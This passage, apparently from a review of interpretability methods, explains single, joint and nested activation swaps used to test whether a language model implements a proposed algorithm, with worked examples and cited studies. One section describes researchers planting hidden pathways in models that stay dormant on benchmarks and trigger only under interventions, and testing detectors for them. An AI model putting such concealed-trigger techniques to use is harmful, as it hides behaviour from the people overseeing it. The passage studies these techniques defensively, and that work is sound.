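| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the words after it | After 31 |
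| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works alone, so both sites look irrelevant when tested separately. According to Prakash and colleagues, the sentence holds an address and the question holds a pointer, and if only one is changed, they no longer match.

The gap is consistent with this, but I would give less weight to the success of the joint swap. Both sites take their states from the same source, and together they cover nearly everything after the story. The success shows that these states together carry the information about who can see whom, but the swap would transfer any mechanism within them, so it doesn't show that the model compares an address with a pointer. A stronger test would take the two sites' states from different sources that agree on who can see whom but differ in other respects.

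Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also tested stories with three characters instead of two, but only on the Qwen model and only when the characters couldn't see each other.

### Three variables in one state

A swap at a single site can change several high-level variables. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this to study how models retrieve an item from a longer list. Suppose the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

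They copied the whole state of the last token from the source into the base, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What happens next depends on what this state contains:

- **A position.** Ann is second in the source, so the model should answer with the second item in the base, "jam".
- **The name in the question.** The model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale".
- **A pointer to the answer itself.** The source's answer is "pie", which is also in the base, so the model should answer "pie".

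If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea". In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the other two kinds of information. This pattern appeared in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the score of item i in the list:

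score(i) = position term + name term (if i = L) + pointer term (if i = R)

L and R are the places in the base list that the name and the pointer indicate. The position term is a bell curve centred on the place the position indicates, so nearby items also get some of the score. The curve's width and the size of the other two terms vary along the list.

They made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places and compared the formula with the model's average probabilities. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability.

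The formula adds the three contributions, but they aren't entirely additive. The name has more effect when it indicates a place near the one given by the position, and less when it indicates a place near the one given by the pointer. The high score supports additivity as a summary of typical behaviour, but averaging over 150 swaps can hide large errors on individual prompts.

One source prompt is enough to produce every combination, because it can make the three kinds of information indicate any three places. But each swap copies all three together in a single state, so these swaps can't show whether the three kinds occupy separate subspaces that an experimenter could change independently.

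Another experiment does overwrite two sites. In the base, the pen is in box A, the ball is in box Q, and the question asks which box holds the ball. The source gives the same facts in the opposite order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the states at both A and Q from the source into the base. If those states carry the positions that the model uses, the model should now answer A. Accuracy was nearly the same as for swaps at the last token, and the important layers were 12 to 19. As with the two drinks, copying only one box's state would have given both boxes the same position.

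### A swap that never produced the predicted answer

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports a negative result from single-source swaps. Zhang and Lu first found that Qwen3.5-9B often fails to use facts it can report. It correctly described the initial state of a scene in 100 of 160 test sequences, but in 50 of those it gave the wrong answer when it had to apply two changes to that state. Stating the initial state in the prompt corrected all 50.

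They also tested whether the model stores an intermediate result that a swap can replace. In one text-only example, the base prompt starts a register at 10, sets it to 2, and then adds 3, giving 5. The source prompt starts at 10, adds 2 to get 12, and then subtracts 1, giving 11. Replacing the base's intermediate value of 2 with the source's 12 should make the model add 3 and answer 15.

These inputs are a good choice because 15 differs from both original answers and from the intermediate value. None of the 384 swaps of intermediate states gave the predicted answer. By the rule of three, the true success rate for such swaps is probably below about 0.8%.

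The result is strong evidence that none of the sites Zhang and Lu tested controls the answer on its own, but much weaker evidence that the model computes no intermediate value. The base prompt still contains the instructions "set to 2" and "add 3", so later layers could recompute the answer from them. The model might also keep copies of the value at several positions. In the experiments on numbers and on who can see whom, single swaps also had little effect, but joint swaps at the same sites changed the answer. Copying all the candidate sites from one source at once would be a sensible next test.

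### How models combine stored values

Several of these results suggest that models retrieve information by matching: they store a label with each item, copy the label to the question, and select the item whose label matches the copy. This explains why changing both the stored label and the copy can restore an answer, while changing only one can redirect the model to another item or leave it without a match. In the arithmetic result, D and L mainly affect digits that the model writes at different times, whereas in the list experiments several kinds of information compete to determine the same answer.

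The evidence for these combinations comes from experiments that changed very few variables. Juan and colleagues changed two, and theirs is the only one of these experiments to mix two sources that both differ from the base. Prakash and colleagues mixed one such source with the base, while Feng and Steinhardt used averages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed three variables, but only by copying them together from one source. The Alpaca study by Wu and colleagues also used one source per swap. The path patching in GPT-2 small took values from an altered source run, but none of these studies did.

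Compute requirements don't fully explain this. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, saved source states from every layer, then patched them one layer at a time. All its interventions took about 16,500 GPU-hours in total. With those states saved, a joint swap would have taken no more compute than a single one. It is harder to find sites that don't overlap and inputs for which the algorithm predicts a distinctive answer.

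The belief stories already nearly meet both requirements. An experimenter could take the character's mark from one story and the object's mark from another, holding the drinks at their base values. If the two marks disagreed, neither drink's address would match the pointer, and the algorithm would predict "unknown". If they agreed, the model should name the matching drink even though the two halves of the pointer came from different stories.

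## Interpreting a pass or a failure

A joint swap can fail because the algorithm is wrong. It can also fail because of badly chosen sites, the leftover state, or the unusual mixture of states that the swap creates. Comparing the results of single, joint and nested swaps helps to narrow down the cause.

| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Single swaps pass, joint swaps fail | The leftover state restores the base's information | Keep the sources and change the base |
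| Single swaps pass, joint swaps fail | The sites overlap | Write the states in both orders |
| Single swaps pass, joint swaps fail | The algorithm is wrong about a combination or a route that single swaps never test | Compare the wrong outputs with a rival algorithm's labels |
| Joint swaps pass with one shared source, fail with different sources | Each site also stores part of the other variable | Keep the copied values and change the sources' other values |
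| Joint swaps pass with one shared source, fail with different sources | The algorithm combines the variables wrongly | Check whether every choice of sources with those values fails |
| Single swaps fail, joint swaps pass | A second copy or a backup hides the effect of each site | Hold the suspected backup at its base state |
| Single swaps fail, joint swaps pass | The network compares the two sites and needs them to match | Use two different sources that agree on the match |
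| Only nested swaps fail | The later site doesn't respond to the earlier one as the algorithm requires | Check whether the output fits the later variable's old value |
| Only nested swaps fail | The later site responds with a state that no input produces | Copy the same value from an ordinary run |
| All swaps pass | The tests were too easy | Keep only tests whose label differs from the base's and sources' answers |
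| All swaps pass | Another algorithm makes the same predictions | Run a swap on which the two disagree |
| All swaps pass | The search for sites could fit almost anything | Repeat the search on an untrained network |

Changing the base is informative when the swap sets every variable the output depends on, because the label is then the same for every base. In the AND network with a leftover copy, writing True into both sites gives True on three of the four bases and False on the fourth, a difference that only the leftover state can cause.

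When joint swaps fail only with different sources, it helps to check whether the failure depends on the values or on the inputs that supply them. In the two-unit AND network, copying True for both variables works with some sources but not with others. The algorithm receives the same two values each time, so the sites must contain something besides their own variables. If every choice of sources with those values failed, the problem would more likely be the algorithm.

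In either case, the passes with one shared source are only weak evidence for the algorithm, as in the belief stories.

In the earlier nested-swap example, where b = a · c and the output is a + b, the swap should raise b from 2 to 6 and give an output of 7. If the network outputs 3, the copied site probably still holds 2 because it didn't respond to the change in a. If the output is neither 3 nor 7, we can copy b from an ordinary run on (3, 2), where it is also 6. An output of 7 would then suggest that the network can use the value but that the altered run stored it in an unusual form.

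### States that no input produces

The main objection to joint swaps is that they can put a network into a state it would never reach without intervention. Training did not optimize the network's behavior in such states, so a failure might result from the unusual state and provide no evidence about whether the network implements the algorithm.

Such states are hard to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of a layer of two neurons whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), two points on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the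 values that the individual coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

In the two-unit AND network, the four natural states form a tilted square, so all 12 swaps that mix two different inputs produce unnatural states. Eleven of these still give the right answer, so an unnatural state doesn't always cause a failure. Rotating the coordinates by −20 degrees aligns the square with the axes. Every swap then lands on one of the four natural states, and the one failure disappears.

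The same paper measured this divergence for three kinds of intervention in language models: adding an average difference between states, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents a state using a few features), and swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered states were further from the natural states than a comparable set of natural states was.

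Some divergence is harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a site's state is positive or negative, replacing 0.2 with 5 changes nothing, even if 5 never occurs alongside the rest of the base state. Other divergence can mislead us. The paper describes a layer with four neurons and the following output, where the sign determines the answer:

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

On ordinary inputs, h1 and h2 are always equal, so they cancel out and only h3 and h4 affect y. Suppose the base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Copying only h2 from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, which matches the source's output as though h2 carried the answer.

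A joint swap that copies both h1 and h2 from this source exposes the mistake, because it gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and y returns to 1. But if h1 and h2 come from different sources, they no longer cancel, and the swap can again change the answer for a reason that never applies on ordinary inputs. The paper describes exact cancellation of this kind as unlikely in practical models.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In another of the paper's examples, an intervention produces the intended answer unless a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, in which case the network gives an unrelated third answer. A test set without such contexts would not reveal the problem.

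#### Detecting a pass for the wrong reason

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to recognize successes that depend on such effects. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed off on every benchmark prompt and turned on only when an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

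The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural states did not work as a warning sign that a success had used a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one.

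A test of the later layers worked better:

1. Record the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. This weakness could matter for joint swaps, which combine states that are each ordinary on their own.

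In the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions. This is reassuring about pathways that push neurons out of range, since the test caught 80% to 94% of the planted ones, but it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept neurons in range. However, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the variable in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of its successes at choosing between "is" and "are". They treat the flagged successes as candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. All of these interventions changed a single site, so the low rates may not carry over to joint swaps.

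#### Keeping the swapped state natural

One remedy is to train the alignment to produce more natural states. For each swap, *Addressing divergent representations* averages natural states that have the values the altered state should have, then penalizes the distance between that average and the altered state. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99% in both cases. Alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes absent from their training.

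For a joint swap, this requires natural examples that have all the new values at once. In hierarchical equality, such examples are easy to find because every combination of Y1 and Y2 occurs on some input. But if an algorithm marks which of three numbers is the largest, no input makes it mark all three, so there are no examples to average.

Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in later layers, and tested this on GPT-2. DAS is especially prone to using hidden pathways because it searches for any direction that produces the label. When easily detectable pathways were present, they accounted for most of the decision in at least 98.5% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. The penalty reduced that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS had no access to the normal directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mostly on planted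 pathways despite the penalty.

### Should the algorithm hold in unnatural states?

A failed joint swap is arguably still evidence against the claim that a network implements an algorithm, even if the swap puts the network in an unnatural state. An algorithm such as Y1 AND Y2 specifies the output for every combination of its variables, wherever the values come from. If the network implements this algorithm at two particular sites, those sites should determine the output in a joint swap too. Excusing every failure as the result of an unnatural state would make the claim impossible to refute.

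How far this reply succeeds depends on what is unnatural about the state.

**If the values occur together on some input**, a failure counts against the alignment. The network can handle the combination when an input produces it, but not when the intervention sets it at the two sites, so the sites don't carry all the relevant information. The algorithm may still be right, as in the two-unit AND network, where choosing different sites removes the failure.

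If the values set by the intervention never occur together, a failure reveals little about how the network processes ordinary inputs, but it refutes the broader claim that the network would follow the algorithm however the algorithm's variables are set. *Addressing divergent representations* likewise argues that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

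**A site's own state has no reading.** Under the formal definition of an alignment, a site's state has a reading only if some input produces it. In a joint swap, every copied state comes from an ordinary run, so each has a reading even if the mixture is new. A nested swap can copy a state that no input produces. We can still calculate a label by applying the same steps to the algorithm, but the prediction now also assumes that the altered site encodes its new value in a form the rest of the network can use, and a failure might refute only that assumption.

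Researchers should therefore state the claim before running the test. If the claim is about ordinary processing, they can report swaps that produce naturally occurring combinations of values separately from the rest. If the claim is that the sites give reliable control over the output, the test has to pass on both kinds of swap.

### Backup behaviour

A swap can also fail because another part of the network compensates for it, which can make an important site look irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over most of their function.

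Suppose a site adds 2 to a score when its value is True and subtracts 2 when it is False, and a positive score means True. A backup compares the site with a leftover copy of the same value. The backup does nothing unless the two disagree, in which case it moves the score by 3 towards the copy's answer.

| Intervention on a True base | Site | Backup | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | True |
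| Site set to False | −2 | 3 | 1 | True |
| Site set to False, backup held at its base state | −2 | 0 | −2 | False |
| Site and leftover copy both set to False | −2 | 0 | −2 | False |

The single swap fails, although the site determines the answer on every ordinary input. Holding the backup at its base state keeps it from reacting and reveals the site's effect. A simple duplicate doesn't react to the change, so holding it fixed wouldn't help, and we would have to swap both copies.

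The third row doesn't justify the original alignment, because changing this site alone doesn't change the answer in the intact network. An alignment whose site includes the leftover copy passes without holding the backup fixed, so it describes the network better.

Swaps may trigger fewer backups than disabling a component does, but joint swaps can still create the kind of disagreement that triggers them. Holding parts of the network fixed also carries a risk. Liu and Chen warn that restricting later neurons can cause parts further on to compensate, which distorts the measured effect.

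### What a full pass proves

If every joint swap passes, for every base and every choice of sources, the sites control the output as the algorithm predicts, as long as their states come from ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a specific alignment, so the result applies to the algorithm paired with the chosen sites.

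*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* distinguishes two relations that could hold between an algorithm and a network. Constructive abstraction is the stronger one. It considers every set of intermediate variables and every state that their sites could have, whether or not an input produces it. Two calculations must then always agree:

- Set the sites to those states, run the network, and translate the result into the algorithm's values.
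- Translate the states first, set the algorithm's variables to the translated values, and run the algorithm.

Interchange abstraction requires the same agreement, but only for states that actual inputs produce at the sites. It covers joint swaps as well as single ones. The paper introduces it because an experimenter may not be able to check arbitrary states.

A network can satisfy interchange abstraction but not constructive abstraction. For example, a network might compute Y1 AND Y2, with site A representing Y1 and site B representing Y2. On every input, each site holds 0 for False or 1 for True, and the network gives the right output for all four combinations of these values. But setting A to 2 makes the network output the opposite of Y2. Every joint swap passes because no source input supplies a 2, so interchange abstraction holds. Constructive abstraction fails because the output fits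 neither reading of the 2. If 2 meant True, the output would equal Y2, and if it meant False, the output would always be False.

This difference matters to someone who plans to steer a model by adding a vector to its state or multiplying a feature's strength, because they need the algorithm to hold for states that no input produces. Predicting the effects of swaps requires only interchange abstraction. Passing joint swaps doesn't guarantee that the algorithm holds for those other states, or even that nested swaps will pass, as in the earlier network that stored a value together with its colour.

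A perfect IIA also doesn't guarantee interchange abstraction, because IIA compares only the final outputs. Both forms of abstraction require the intermediate variables to match too. In the earlier example with a sum S and a total T, changing the site for S must also give the site for T its new value. A network could output the right total through a path that bypasses the site for T, leaving that site in its old state. To detect this, the experimenter has to read the site for T after the swap, or pass its state on in a nested swap.

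### Several algorithms can pass

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True. The network was small enough to try every group of neurons as a site. They tested two algorithms, and each aligned perfectly with the network in several places.

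Méloux and colleagues describe IIA as a score for each variable, and take perfect scores on all variables to mean that the network and the high-level model agree under every possible intervention. The AND network with a leftover copy shows that swapping one variable at a time doesn't justify that conclusion. Joint swaps might therefore eliminate some of the rival explanations.

Multi-source interventions can distinguish two algorithms that single-source interventions cannot, when the algorithms differ only on combinations that single swaps never reach. Suppose the task is to find the largest of three numbers, and both algorithms start by marking the largest. One then outputs the sum of all the marked numbers, and the other outputs the sum of the two largest marked numbers. At most two numbers are marked after any single-source swap, so the algorithms always agree. If a joint swap marks all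 three numbers in (9, 2, 4), the first algorithm outputs 15 and the second outputs 13.

Joint swaps can also clarify why one variable seems to be in two places. If site B copies site A, either could appear to be the variable's site. Writing True into A and False into B shows which one the output follows. If it always follows B, the two sites may be successive stages of the same computation, in which case an explanation that places the variable at A doesn't conflict with one that places it at B.

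But testing every joint swap still leaves some ambiguity. With a bias of −1.4, for example, the two-unit AND network passes every swap whether the sites are the raw units or the rotated directions. Comparing the output scores would distinguish the two alignments, because the score with the raw units depends on which source supplied a value.

Whether non-uniqueness is a problem depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Two alignments that pass the same tests would then be equally acceptable. Someone who wants to know which computation the network performs needs stricter criteria or other kinds of evidence.

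### Flexible maps can fit almost anything

The problem becomes much worse if the alignment can use any reversible map instead of a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is such a map that aligns the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. Another concerns the outputs the later layers can produce.

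The reason is easiest to see for a single layer. If every input has its own hidden state, that state identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the algorithm's values from the hidden state and put them in separate coordinates, even if the network never computes them. After a swap, the reverse map can turn the new coordinates into whatever hidden state makes the later layers give the label, so the map itself does the computation attributed to the network.

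Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in language models from the Pythia family. When the task was to choose the correct name from two, their maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task.

Joint swaps test new combinations of coordinates, but in principle an unrestricted map can still pass by sending each combination to a hidden state that produces the right output. Joint swaps can help in practice if the experimenter leaves some combinations out of the map's training. A map that has only memorized a suitable state for each training combination may fail on the combinations left out, although one flexible enough to learn the algorithm itself could still pass.

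The map therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the score. One option is to require a rotation, but this assumes that the network stores the variables in separate directions, and there is good evidence that some networks store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests comparing the trained network with an untrained copy. An experimenter can gradually increase the complexity of the map for both and see how much less complexity the trained network needs to pass.
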